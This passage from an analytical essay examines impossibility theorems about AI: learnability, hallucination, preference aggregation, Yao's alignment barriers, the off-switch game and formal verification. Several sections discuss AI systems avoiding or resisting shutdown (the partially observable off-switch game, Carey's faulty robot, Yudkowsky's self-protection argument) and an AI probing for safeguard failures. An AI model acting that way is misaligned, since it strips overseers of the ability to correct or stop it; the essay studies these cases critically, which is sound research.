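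Ingenia's easy conditions don't show that the real task is at least as hard as hers. Van Rooij and colleagues made her problem easier by giving her perfect data and a very low target, but they made it harder by requiring a method that works on any distribution, whereas real engineers need one that works on only a single distribution.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) credits van Rooij and colleagues for stating their argument as a proof, because this made it possible to find exactly where it fails. Many other sceptical arguments about language models are too informal to check this way.

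### Can anyone repair the proof?

Guerzhoy's criticism has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the original proof. Van Rooij and Guest still rely on the theorem. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning, but they don't answer the objection about D.

One possible defence is that D isn't completely arbitrary, since a fast process has to be able to generate it. Guerzhoy replies that this condition still allows far too much. It permits data unlike real human behaviour, in which chess moves break the rules and people often type random strings of characters.

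A better defence starts from van Rooij and colleagues' own claim that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. Some computations are infeasible to learn from their inputs and outputs, such as cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is very hard to reverse. If people can do these by hand, human behaviour includes things that no fast method can learn.

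Guerzhoy answers that the difficulty depends on what the data include. If the data include the person's working, the problem may become much easier. Without it, the problem may be impossible for an uninteresting reason. For example, nobody can predict a message encrypted with a one-time pad, a secret random key used only once, without seeing the pad. Possibly, people also carry out only algorithms that someone has already written down. An AI could then learn a hash function by reading its description, as a programmer does, instead of guessing it from examples.

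This defence also changes the conclusion. It might show that an AI can't learn to predict every human action, but an AI that failed only at guessing the results of hidden calculations would still be very human-like. To prove more, someone would have to define the distribution of human behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn. Guerzhoy doesn't rule out such a proof or claim to have shown that AGI is learnable. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable.

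He also doubts that sceptics can take P ≠ NP for granted here. Physical processes on Earth have already produced beings with human-level language. If producing such beings is intractable, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. This argument counts against the broader claim that *creating* human-level cognition is infeasible by any method. It doesn't affect the theorem itself, because evolution didn't learn from examples of human behaviour.

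Even a repaired proof would only describe what happens as situations become more and more complex, so it wouldn't by itself show that situations of ordinary size are out of reach. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, argues that complexity theory sets no practical limits on AI, partly for this reason. A method that takes 1.0001<sup>n</sup> steps for a situation of size n counts as intractable, but it needs fewer than three steps when n is 10,000 and about 10<sup>43</sup> when n is a million. To rule out human-level AI within decades, van Rooij and colleagues would need to know how fast the number of steps grows and how large n is for the situations people deal with.

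### No free lunch

It is easy to make a similar mistake with the no-free-lunch theorems. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists them alongside undecidability and uncontainability. Roughly, the version about learning is that every learning method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen if we average over all possible problems.

Suppose a robot sorts parcels into bins A and B. Parcels are small or large and red or blue, so there are four kinds. Each kind can go in either bin, which gives 16 possible sorting rules. The robot has seen where small red, small blue and large red parcels go, and must predict the bin for large blue ones.

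Consider two learning methods. The pattern-seeker checks whether size alone or colour alone explains what it has seen. If so, it applies that pattern to the large blue parcels, and if not, it picks bin A. The contrarian always makes the opposite prediction. The table shows how many of the rules each gets right:

| Method | All 16 rules | The 4 rules where size alone or colour alone decides | The other 12 rules |
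|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern-seeker | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Contrarian | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The two methods tie over all 16 rules, as the theorem requires. But if the warehouse sorts by size or by colour, the pattern-seeker is always right and the contrarian is always wrong. The tie depends on giving equal weight to every rule, including ones that no warehouse would use.

The theorems therefore don't rule out a machine learning well in the world we live in, where problems have a lot of structure in common. They show that a method needs a built-in preference for certain patterns over others, which researchers call an inductive bias. Guerzhoy's example is the convolutional network, a kind of neural network whose design suits natural images. Children also learn to behave like the people around them from a limited number of examples, so some set of biases is good enough for learning human behaviour, and nobody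 has proved that engineers can't find one.

The Ingenia theorem is about the worst case, while the no-free-lunch theorems are about an average over all cases. We can't infer from either how hard a particular problem is without further facts about that problem.

### "Human-like" in late 2026

By late 2026, AI systems could hold long conversations, write substantial software and prove conjectures that had been open for decades. The Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) describes AI as bringing "most of the good implications of P=NP" while leaving cryptographic codes unbroken. So systems can be very useful even on problems intractable in the worst case. How much this counts against van Rooij and colleagues depends on what "human-like" means.

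Their formal definition of human-level AI requires doing only slightly better than guessing. They write that existing AI systems fail to meet even this standard, which is very hard to believe. Suppose a question calls for a 20-character answer made of letters and spaces. There are about 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> possible strings, so even if a million of them were reasonable answers, a random guess would succeed about once in 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> attempts. A chatbot that answered sensibly one time in a hundred would do vastly better than guessing, and current chatbots do far better than that. This is strong evidence against their statement about existing systems, at least for conversations of ordinary length. It doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns situations of ever-increasing size.

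"Human-level" more often means able to do what people can do. Van Rooij and colleagues describe a person who plays chess, works out why an angry opponent has left the room, and later uses the episode in a novel. The new proofs and software are good evidence that machine learning can reach or exceed human ability in some demanding fields. They make it much harder to argue that what companies are building must be a decoy, though they don't show that a single system can match people at everything.

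"Human-like" can also mean behaving as people do, mistakes included. Proving a difficult theorem is weak evidence of this, since hardly any people can do it. Van Rooij and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems seemed human-like until researchers tested them more rigorously, and this evidence is relevant whether or not their own theorem is. They also say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough, but if every success is blamed on poor testing, no result could count against their view.

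Finally, a system might be human-like in how it works inside. Van Rooij and colleagues warn that similar behaviour doesn't establish this. Two programs can produce the same sorted list by different methods, so psychologists shouldn't assume that a language model thinks as people do just because it gives the same answers. This is a good point, and it doesn't depend on the theorem.

Arguments about AI risk mostly depend on the second meaning, and often on only part of it. The APS systems in Carlsmith's argument, for example, could be bad at small talk and make mistakes no person would make, so a proof that machines can't learn to behave like people wouldn't show that nobody can build APS systems.

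## Theorems against perfect truthfulness and perfect alignment

Some impossibility theorems prove that no system can avoid every error, but people cite them as proof that AI systems will fail often or badly. Two common examples are the claims that hallucination is inevitable and that alignment is impossible.

"Hallucination" usually means a plausible falsehood from a language model, such as an invented court case, but the theorems define it in different ways. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) counts every wrong answer as a hallucination. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) count plausible false statements. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) counts unearned confidence, even when the answer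 is true.

| Paper | What counts as a hallucination | May the model decline to answer? | What the theorem establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Any output except the one correct one | Yes, if it answers some unfamiliar questions | Errors on infinitely many questions, at no particular rate |
| Kalai and Vempala | A false statement about an arbitrary fact | No | A minimum error rate, for some models |
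| Kalai and colleagues | A plausible falsehood | Yes | A minimum error rate, for some models |
| Karpowicz | More confidence than the model's components supplied | Yes, but ignoring relevant knowledge is another fault | Four good properties conflict under certain conditions |

### Errors on infinitely many questions

Xu and colleagues use a trick similar to the one in the halting problem. They list the models as h<sub>0</sub>, h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub> and so on, and list all possible questions as s<sub>0</sub>, s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub> and so on. They then define a "ground truth" function f, which gives the correct answer to each question, so that:

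f(s<sub>i</sub>) differs from all of h<sub>0</sub>(s<sub>i</sub>), h<sub>1</sub>(s<sub>i</sub>), …, h<sub>i</sub>(s<sub>i</sub>)

Model h<sub>5</sub> is therefore wrong about s<sub>5</sub> and every later question, and every other model is also wrong infinitely often.

This construction uses no facts about the world. If s<sub>0</sub> is "What is the capital of France?" and h<sub>0</sub> outputs "Paris", then f assigns a different correct answer. The theorem therefore proves that every model fails under some possible set of correct answers, but the informal claim is that every model fails under the actual one. Xu and colleagues connect the two by describing their formal world as part of the real one, but that doesn't make f's answers actually true. Guerzhoy found a similar gap in the Ingenia theorem, which proves that every learning method fails on some data but not that it fails on human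 behaviour.

Xu and colleagues also name real tasks that are too long for current models, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 100 there are more than 10<sup>30</sup> strings. But a model could decline to try, and Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also accept that their main theorem doesn't apply to a model that looks up answers in an outside database.

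Even where the theorem applies, infinitely many errors can be extremely rare. Suppose questions of n words come up with probability 1/2<sup>n</sup>, and a model is wrong about every question longer than 30 words and no others. It is wrong about infinitely many questions, but on average it errs less than once per billion questions asked.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that enough correct training data can make the probability of error as small as we like, even though infinitely many errors remain. Their proof uses a program that memorizes the answers to short questions. The program would need too much data to be practical, but the proof shows that "inevitable" doesn't imply "frequent". They point to an article in which a journalist used the inevitability result to argue that hallucinations "can't be stopped".

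### A minimum error rate

Kalai and Vempala prove a result about frequency, but only for calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain. A language model is calibrated in their sense if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in real text with about the same probability.

Suppose 20 percent of the statements in the training data appear only once. We can then estimate, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing, that about 20 percent of future statements will be absent from the training data. A calibrated model must therefore leave about 20 percent of its probability for unseen statements. If those statements give people's birthdays, the training data provides no way to distinguish the true ones from the false ones. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so nearly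 all of that probability goes to false statements.

The minimum rate depends on the kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala suggest that it might be about half for posts about what somebody had for lunch, since many such facts appear only once. It may be close to zero for the titles of books and articles, which usually appear many times. They find no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about arithmetic. *Innovation* (2026) adds that, without one of their assumptions, the bound becomes vacuous once the training set is large enough. Kalai and Vempala warn that their result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable".

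Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that receive questions and can answer "I don't know". For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, their bound holds with at least 99 percent probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, w is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If s is 20 percent, w is 364, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the model must be wrong at least 18 percent of the time.

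A model that always declines makes no errors, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because its δ must be at least 18 percent. Any model that declines often enough to avoid these errors is no longer calibrated. Kalai and colleagues describe a simpler case, a program that answers what it can from a database and a calculator and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have completed only the first stage of training, learning to predict text. Later training can reduce both calibration and hallucination.

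They think hallucinations persist after that partly because tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong, so "I don't know" earns nothing. Tests could instead subtract points for wrong answers. If a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 9, a model that was 80 percent sure would have an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it would do better to decline and score 0. No theorem prevents developers from making this change.

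### When a true answer counts as a hallucination

Karpowicz treats a language model as many components that compete to influence the answer. He argues that the answer should ideally report the components' knowledge truthfully, add no confidence they didn't supply, draw on every relevant component, and be the best answer their knowledge allows. He proves in an idealized model that no way of combining the components meets all four conditions when the components compete over a fact they all hold. In a related model, combining components that disagree about the outcome produces more confidence than they justify.

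Suppose a model has learned that two countries held trade talks but not how the talks ended. It could output only "I don't know", which leaves out what it has learned, or it could fabricate a 15 percent tariff cut. It could also report the talks and add that the outcome is unknown. Karpowicz objects that users may find this last answer unsatisfying, but that is a much smaller problem than a falsehood.

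He says clearly that excess confidence can accompany a correct answer, and that he hasn't proved that every model or every query must fail. But a reader who sees only the title is likely to think he has proved that falsehoods are uncontrollable.

### Arrow's theorem and human preferences

"Alignment is impossible" also has several meanings. One version begins with the fact that people disagree. Developers often train chatbots by asking people to compare replies and then fitting a reward model, a program that gives each reply a score, to their choices. Suppose three people rank replies A, B and C:

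| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cleo | C | A | B |

Ana and Cleo prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cleo prefer C to A. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, and no scores can match them, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. As Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, explain, no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet all of these conditions:

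- It always produces a consistent overall ranking, whatever rankings people give it.
- It ranks A above B if everyone does.
- It decides between A and B using only how each person ranks A against B.
- It has no dictator, someone whose preferences always prevail.

The usual solution is to drop the third condition. A Borda count, for example, gives each reply 2 points for every first place and 1 for every second place. A, B and C then tie with 3 points each. If Ben moves C from second place to last, A has 4 points and B has 3, so A beats B even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. This may seem odd, but it is not a serious problem. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), the usual way of fitting a reward model produces the same ranking as a Borda count, so developers already accept this oddity.

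A problem remains because reasonable voting rules can disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which three well-known rules each rank a different option first. Somebody has to choose the rule, and that choice can decide the result.

But Arrow's theorem doesn't show that AI can't be aligned with humanity. It concerns rules that combine rankings, and Conitzer and colleagues point out that people could also give ratings, which carry more information. It also doesn't address whether an AI will follow whatever rule we choose. And if everyone prefers surviving to being killed by an AI, any rule that meets the second condition will rank survival higher, so the theorem is no obstacle to the kind of alignment that matters most in arguments about extinction.

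*Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024) cites Arrow's theorem as a way to prove that no AI system can treat all its users and supervisors equally. This claim is wrong as stated, because a Borda count gives every person's ranking the same weight.

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) concludes that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible", where RLHF is training on human feedback. The argument relies on a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen. Suppose one person ranks three outputs 3, 1, 2 from best to worst, and another ranks them 2, 3, 1. If the first person has the right to decide between 1 and 2, that rules out 2. If the second has the right to decide between 2 and 3, that rules out 3. Both prefer 3 to 1, which rules out 1, so no output is left.

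Sen's theorem is that no rule can always respect both such rights and unanimous preferences. Mishra writes that any AI trained this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect, but that doesn't follow, because the conflict arises only for some combinations of preferences. A chatbot can also avoid the conflict by giving different users different answers, if people care only about the answers they receive. Mishra recommends something similar, building models for particular groups, and asks developers to disclose how they combine feedback.

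Cycles may still be common. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that if people's rankings are random in a certain way, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible replies grows. (*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* says this happens as the number of people grows, which is a different claim.) Real people's rankings may be less random than the model assumes. Liu and colleagues also analyse a training method that doesn't use a reward model. With Ana, Ben and Cleo, it would produce a system that gives each of the three replies a third of the time.

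### "The Alignment Trap"

Other papers claim that alignment is impossible even when we know what we want. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) claims that its theorems rule out approaches including interpretability research and debate between AI systems. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that machine learning can't produce safe AI because we use it precisely when we can't write down all the rules. Yao offers five mathematical barriers as confirmation.

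The barriers mostly concern ε, the share of inputs on which a system acts unsafely. Perfect safety means that ε is zero.

| Barrier | Claim | Does it require exactly zero error? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Training will almost never reach a safe system | Yes |
| Checking | No fast method can verify safety | In effect, yes |
| Learning | A finite amount of data can't guarantee safety | Yes, except for a separate point about rare disasters |
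| Storing | Only one of a vast number of possible behaviours is safe | Yes |
| Training | Making a system more capable makes it less safe | No, but Yao gives only an informal argument |

The first barrier still allows near-perfect results, just as a dart that will almost certainly miss the exact centre of a board can still land within a millimetre of it.

The proof of the checking barrier requires a tolerance smaller than the lowest error rate an imperfect system could have, although the barrier is supposed to hold even for small positive errors. Suppose the input is 20 on–off switches, which have 1,048,576 equally likely settings. One unsafe setting makes the error rate ε about one in a million. The proof covers only tolerances below that, which allow no unsafe settings.

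Larger error rates are easier to check by random testing, and Yao treats rates above 1 percent as verifiable. If 300 random tests all pass, we can be about 95 percent confident that ε is below 1 percent, however complicated the system is. We would need about 3 million passing tests to be equally confident that ε is below one in a million. This method works only if the tests resemble real use and we can recognize a failure.

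Yao also describes a trap hidden with a secret key, and concludes that checking for it would take an exponential amount of computation. But the trap makes about half of all inputs catastrophic, so 20 random tests would miss it only about once in a million.

Yao does claim a general theorem that extends the barriers to every positive error rate. Under this theorem, the systems with an error rate of at most ε have no volume in the space of possible systems, so a random choice would never find one. The proof wrongly treats the systems with at most 1 percent error as a subset of those with at most, say, 0.5 percent, when the reverse is true. The theorem also can't be right, because it would imply that the systems with at most 100 percent error, which include every possible system, have no volume.

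Yao's own experiment is consistent with this. Of 50,000 randomly chosen simple systems, 186 (0.372 percent) had an error rate below 1 percent before any training.

### When a tiny failure rate is too high

Defenders of these theorems can reply that approximate safety may not be enough for a very powerful system. In Yao's example, an AI that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails once in a billion decisions would fail every 11.6 days. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, also argues that rare failures can add up at scale. But he notes that theorems like Yao's are about worst cases and don't imply that every restricted system is hard to check.

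This reply is a serious one, but it requires several facts that the theorems don't supply. The expected number of catastrophes is:

N × p × c

where N is the number of decisions, p is the failure rate on the inputs the system actually meets, and c is the chance that a failure becomes a catastrophe before anyone can stop it. Yao's calculation sets c to 1. If safeguards caught all but one failure in 10,000, the 31 catastrophes a year would become about one every 320 years.

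To support the reply, the defender first needs a theorem that p can't fall below some positive number. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Yao proves this. Kalai and colleagues do, but for base models and facts such as birthdays, where c is usually tiny. The defender then needs evidence that N and c are large enough to make that minimum dangerous.

Yao also argues that as AI becomes more capable, the error rate society tolerates will shrink toward zero. But that rate can stay positive at every actual level of capability, so this argument doesn't make the zero-error theorems apply.

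Another version of the reply is that average failure rates don't matter if something is searching for the worst case. Yao expects a capable AI with bad goals to look for situations where its safeguards fail. This assumes that the AI has such goals and that it can find failures its inspectors can't. The checking barrier doesn't support the second assumption, because if finding an unsafe input takes too long for the inspectors, it also takes too long for anyone else with the same methods and computing power. A superhuman AI might have much better methods, or someone might have planted the flaw and know where it is, but anyone defending the reply has to argue for one of these.

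People who rely on approximate safety also need extra premises. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) compares AI with aircraft design, where engineers' safety arguments use a target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, a rate they have not measured. AI developers can't calculate a comparable figure, because they lack data on how often catastrophes occur, their systems keep changing, and nobody can list all the ways those systems might fail.

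*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) makes one such premise explicit. Its argument for deploying an AI relies on a low error rate and works only in low-stakes settings, where it would take many bad actions to cause unacceptable harm. If a single action could cause such harm, developers can't rely on correcting the system as they go, and the system might behave well until its first chance to do serious damage. The low-stakes premise probably fails for the most dangerous superhuman systems, but it could hold for earlier ones used under careful conditions for alignment research.

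## Proofs that an AI system is safe: the off-switch game and machine-checked certificates

People also cite theorems as reassurance about AI, and these too can prove less than readers suppose. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) contains one of the best known, a proof that a robot unsure what people want can gain by leaving its off switch alone instead of disabling it. Stuart Russell, a co-author, has treated this as an important step towards "provably beneficial AI".

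### A robot that gains by asking

In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person. It aims to maximize the value to the person, but it has only a probability distribution for U. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to approve it or press the switch.

Suppose U is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 2. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average. If the robot waits, a person with perfect judgment allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, for a value of 0. The action has a two-thirds chance of being good, with an average value of 1 in that case, so waiting is worth about 0.67 on average.

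In general, the robot's gain from waiting for a perfect judge, compared with its next best option, is the smaller of two numbers:

Δ = min{ Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }

The first number is what the robot gains by waiting rather than switching itself off (0.67 here), and the second is what it gains by waiting rather than acting at once (0.17). Neither can be negative, and both are positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. So even a robot that is 99 percent sure of its plan has a reason to wait. It has this reason only because the person's choice carries information about U. Lightning could also switch the robot off, but it would be as likely to stop a good plan as a bad one, so the robot gains nothing by staying exposed to it.

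People make mistakes, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show a big red off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool. The table shows how mistakes change the example.

| The person | Acting at once | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Wrong 10% of the time, whatever is at stake | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Wrong 20% of the time, whatever is at stake | 0.50 | 0.50 |
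| Wrong 30% of the time, whatever is at stake | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Tosses a coin if U is between −0.6 and 0.6, otherwise right | 0.50 | 0.61 |

The person in the last row is also wrong 20 percent of the time, but only when little is at stake, so the robot still gains by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume roughly this kind of error, which becomes rarer as the stakes rise. This assumption may fit a careful adult choosing a hotel, but it is less convincing for someone the robot's plan has confused.

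A confident robot tolerates far fewer errors. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, imagines an assistant, Rob, which is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If the chance that Alice's answer misrepresents what she wants exceeds about 1.2 percent, Rob does better by booking without asking. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself.

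Neth accepts that a robot with reasonable starting beliefs and good reasons for its confidence should sometimes ignore a refusal that is a slip of the tongue. But a robot that starts with strange beliefs will dismiss a sincere refusal in the same way. The game was attractive because nobody had to write down exactly what people value. Once the game allows for human mistakes, somebody has to write down good starting beliefs about those values, and Neth expects that to be about as hard.

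Designers also can't just make the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies has a stronger incentive to wait but produces less value, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

### Other assumptions, and two meanings of "off switch"

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when a robot has information that a person lacks, the best strategy for the pair can include the robot avoiding shutdown, even if the person is perfectly rational. Suppose a supervisor's camera shows a robot heading for a closed door, but the robot's sensors show that someone has just opened it. The supervisor has a good reason to press the off switch, and the robot has a good reason to prevent that. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can even make the robot defer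 less. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a similar kind of agent will respect shutdown requests under four conditions, including that the agent knows what the human has observed and that the human doesn't request shutdown when it isn't needed.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that, in their game, the robot can learn more about U only from the person's decision about the switch. If it had other ways to learn, it might disable the switch, use one of them, and then decide for itself.

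The theorem also assumes that the robot maximizes expected utility. As Neth points out, some agents that give extra weight to the worst case will turn down free information because it might mislead them. The coherence arguments don't guarantee that advanced AI will maximize expected utility, so this assumption needs support too.

Even when all the theorem's assumptions hold, "lets people switch it off" has two meanings. In the theorem, the robot leaves the switch alone because it expects the person's decision to improve the outcome. People who ask for an off switch usually want one that works when the robot expects their decision to make the outcome worse.

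Researchers also define the goal in different ways, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes. Nate Soares and colleagues wanted agents that tolerate or assist attempts to turn them off, and that tend to repair a broken shutdown button. Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, and that doesn't try to prevent or cause the press. The 2026 paper makes the requirement depend on the circumstances, which would allow a car to ignore a toddler's attempt to shut it down. A robot in the off-switch game might satisfy any of these definitions while it is unsure of its plan and trusts the person's judgement, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this at other times.

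### Carey's faulty robot

An off switch is most useful when something has gone wrong with the robot, and that is the case in which the theorem may not apply. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example with a single error in the robot's code. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot tries to learn what a person values and act on it.)

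The robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky option is therefore worth either 2 or −50. Only the human knows θ, and a working robot learns about it from the human's instructions. But there is a 10 percent chance that the programmers typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign, so that the robot values the risky option at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are better than the safe option, so the faulty robot takes the risk whatever the human says. If the human's protests convince it that θ is 1, it prefers the risky option even more strongly.

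This disaster happens 5 percent of the time. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value of running the robot is at most:

0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6

Adding a shutdown instruction that the robot can ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on. If the programmers instead force the robot to obey the instruction, the human can order the safe option and then shut down the robot if it disobeys. This strategy is worth 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

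That solution fails if the robot can avoid the places where the shutdown instruction works. Carey considers rewarding the robot for shutting down, but a large reward makes a working robot shut down too. A reward exactly equal to what the robot expects to lose makes it indifferent, and then it will avoid the switch for any tiny gain, such as reusing the switch's parts. Carey concludes that engineers should aim for a small shutdown module whose code they can rigorously verify, in a system with no incentive to remove it. The switch would then not depend on every other part being right.

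Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) quotes Russell's answer to a related objection from Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky argued that an AI learning human values will foresee a time when it has learned all it can and will act on its best estimate, so it has reason to protect itself until then. If that estimate is badly wrong, people will be unable to correct it.

Russell replied that an AI could become certain of terrible values only if its designers had assigned zero probability to all others. He added that if the designers had ruled out people's true values but allowed for ones that would bring people 99.9 percent as much benefit, people would probably still do far better than by their own efforts.

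The first reply is right about the mathematics, and Carey's robot fits its description because the correct formula isn't among the possibilities the robot considers. The disagreement is over how likely such a mistake is. Carey expects designers to rely on shortcuts, because nobody can compute with every possible world and set of values, and any shortcut may leave out something important.

The second reply depends on what counts as a small error. A wrong sign is a tiny error in the code, but it turns a loss of 50 into an apparent gain of 54. Russell's 0.1 percent measures the error by its results. Yudkowsky thinks any learning rule anyone can currently state would lead to results far from what people value. Neither side has a theorem about how large the errors will be.

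Hadfield-Menell had already accepted part of the worry in a 2021 interview on AXRP. He described a repeated version of the game in which the robot could not represent some of the things people cared about. If enough of them were missing, the robot could disobey in the first round and might never recover, ending up "confidently wrong". Irrelevant extra features did little harm, because the robot eventually ruled them out. He concluded that a robot should weigh up whether to follow its instructions only if its designers have identified what matters well, as may be true of self-driving cars. Otherwise it should defer, at least for a long initial period. This advice is sensible, but it relies on the designers' judgement of their own work.

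### What a proof checker certifies

Carey's verified module would need a different kind of proof, one about a particular piece of code. A proof checker such as Lean can make these proofs very reliable. In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura (2026) explains that a small trusted kernel does Lean's checking, and that other programs can check the proofs independently. It therefore doesn't matter how long a proof is, or whether a person or an AI wrote it.

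Lean certifies that the theorem in the file follows from the definitions and axioms it uses. It does not certify that the theorem means what its author intended. Suppose engineers want to prove that the warehouse robot's motors are off whenever a person is within two metres. They might write either of these:

- For every moment t, if a person is within two metres at t, the motors are off at t.
- For some moment t, if a person is within two metres at t, the motors are off at t.

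They want the first statement. The second is true if there is even one moment when nobody is near the robot, because an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false. A robot that ran people over every afternoon would satisfy the second statement if the warehouse was empty at night. Lean would accept a correct proof of either statement.

This sort of thing happens in practice. Lean accepted Li's definition of aligned preferences, for example, although its safety constraint excluded nothing.

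A name can also mislead readers when the code is right. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, used Lean to verify that Q-learning, a classic method for learning the value of each action, almost surely converges to the correct values under certain conditions. The code describes a random process called a Markov chain, and one line requires it to satisfy "IsMarkovKernel", a condition from Lean's main mathematical library. Most readers would take this to be the usual Markov property, that the past doesn't matter once the current state is known. But Zhang warns that it means only that the probabilities in the rule for moving between states add up to 1. A rule that sends a robot left with probability 0.3 and right with probability 0.7 passes, and one with 0.3 and 0.6 fails. Zhang's process does have the usual Markov property, but that is because the rule takes only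 the current state as its input.

### Judging whether a statement means what it should

AI systems now translate large amounts of mathematics into Lean, so researchers have had to work out how to check the translations. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) list four requirements in *AIPROVER*. Lean's kernel must accept the code, and the proof must contain no placeholders such as "sorry", which marks a missing step. The formal theorem must state exactly what the original does, without adding assumptions or dropping conditions. The formal proof must also follow the original's strategy. Lean checks the first two requirements, but a judge has to assess the others.

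Jana and colleagues cite ShadowBench, a test on research-level mathematics, in which the best system's statements compiled 61.8 percent of the time but matched the original's meaning only 11.2 percent of the time.

One kind of check compares the new statement with a trusted formal version, for example by testing whether each implies the other. This test needs care because any two provable statements trivially imply each other. Other checks use a trained model to compare the formal statement directly with the original text. A few examine the proof itself, for instance to see whether the translator fixed a faulty step without saying so.

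Jana and colleagues use such judgements to train their own system, giving a reward of 0.50 for an unfinished proof of the right theorem and only 0.30 for a finished proof of the wrong one. When they added their system to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the share of problems with a correct translation rose from 41.9 to 79.8 percent, which still left about a fifth without one.

They say a judge is necessary because comparing meanings is undecidable, but undecidability doesn't prevent anyone from settling a particular case, as the dispute about containment showed. The more basic difficulty, as with Carnap's explications, is that one side of the comparison is informal. Mathematicians can at least read the formal version of a well-known theorem and agree on whether it is right. Agreeing on a formal version of "this AI will not harm anyone" is much harder, and there is no trusted version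 to compare it with.

### "Guaranteed safe" AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Russell, proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

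The warehouse robot shows how the parts interact. The engineers' first proof assumed that people stand still. Suppose their new world model lets people move at most one cell per step. The engineers can no longer guarantee the old specification, that the robot never shares a cell with a person, because someone could walk into a parked robot. So they change it to "the robot never moves into a cell that a person is in or is entering". They also change the policy so that the robot moves forward only if the nearest person ahead is at least three cells away. In one step, the robot and the person can then close the distance by at most two cells, which leaves them at least one cell apart, so the proof works.

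Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, set out what such a proof assumes. ("Π1" is a logician's label for a statement that something holds in every case, such as "no input ever leads to a collision".) Tests can refute a statement like this but can't establish it when there are too many cases to try. A proof can, but it shows that the real system is safe only if four things are true:

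- The verifier accepts only genuine proofs.
- The mathematical theory behind the proofs is consistent.
- The formal specification captures what people mean by "safe".
- The model matches the system that people actually use.

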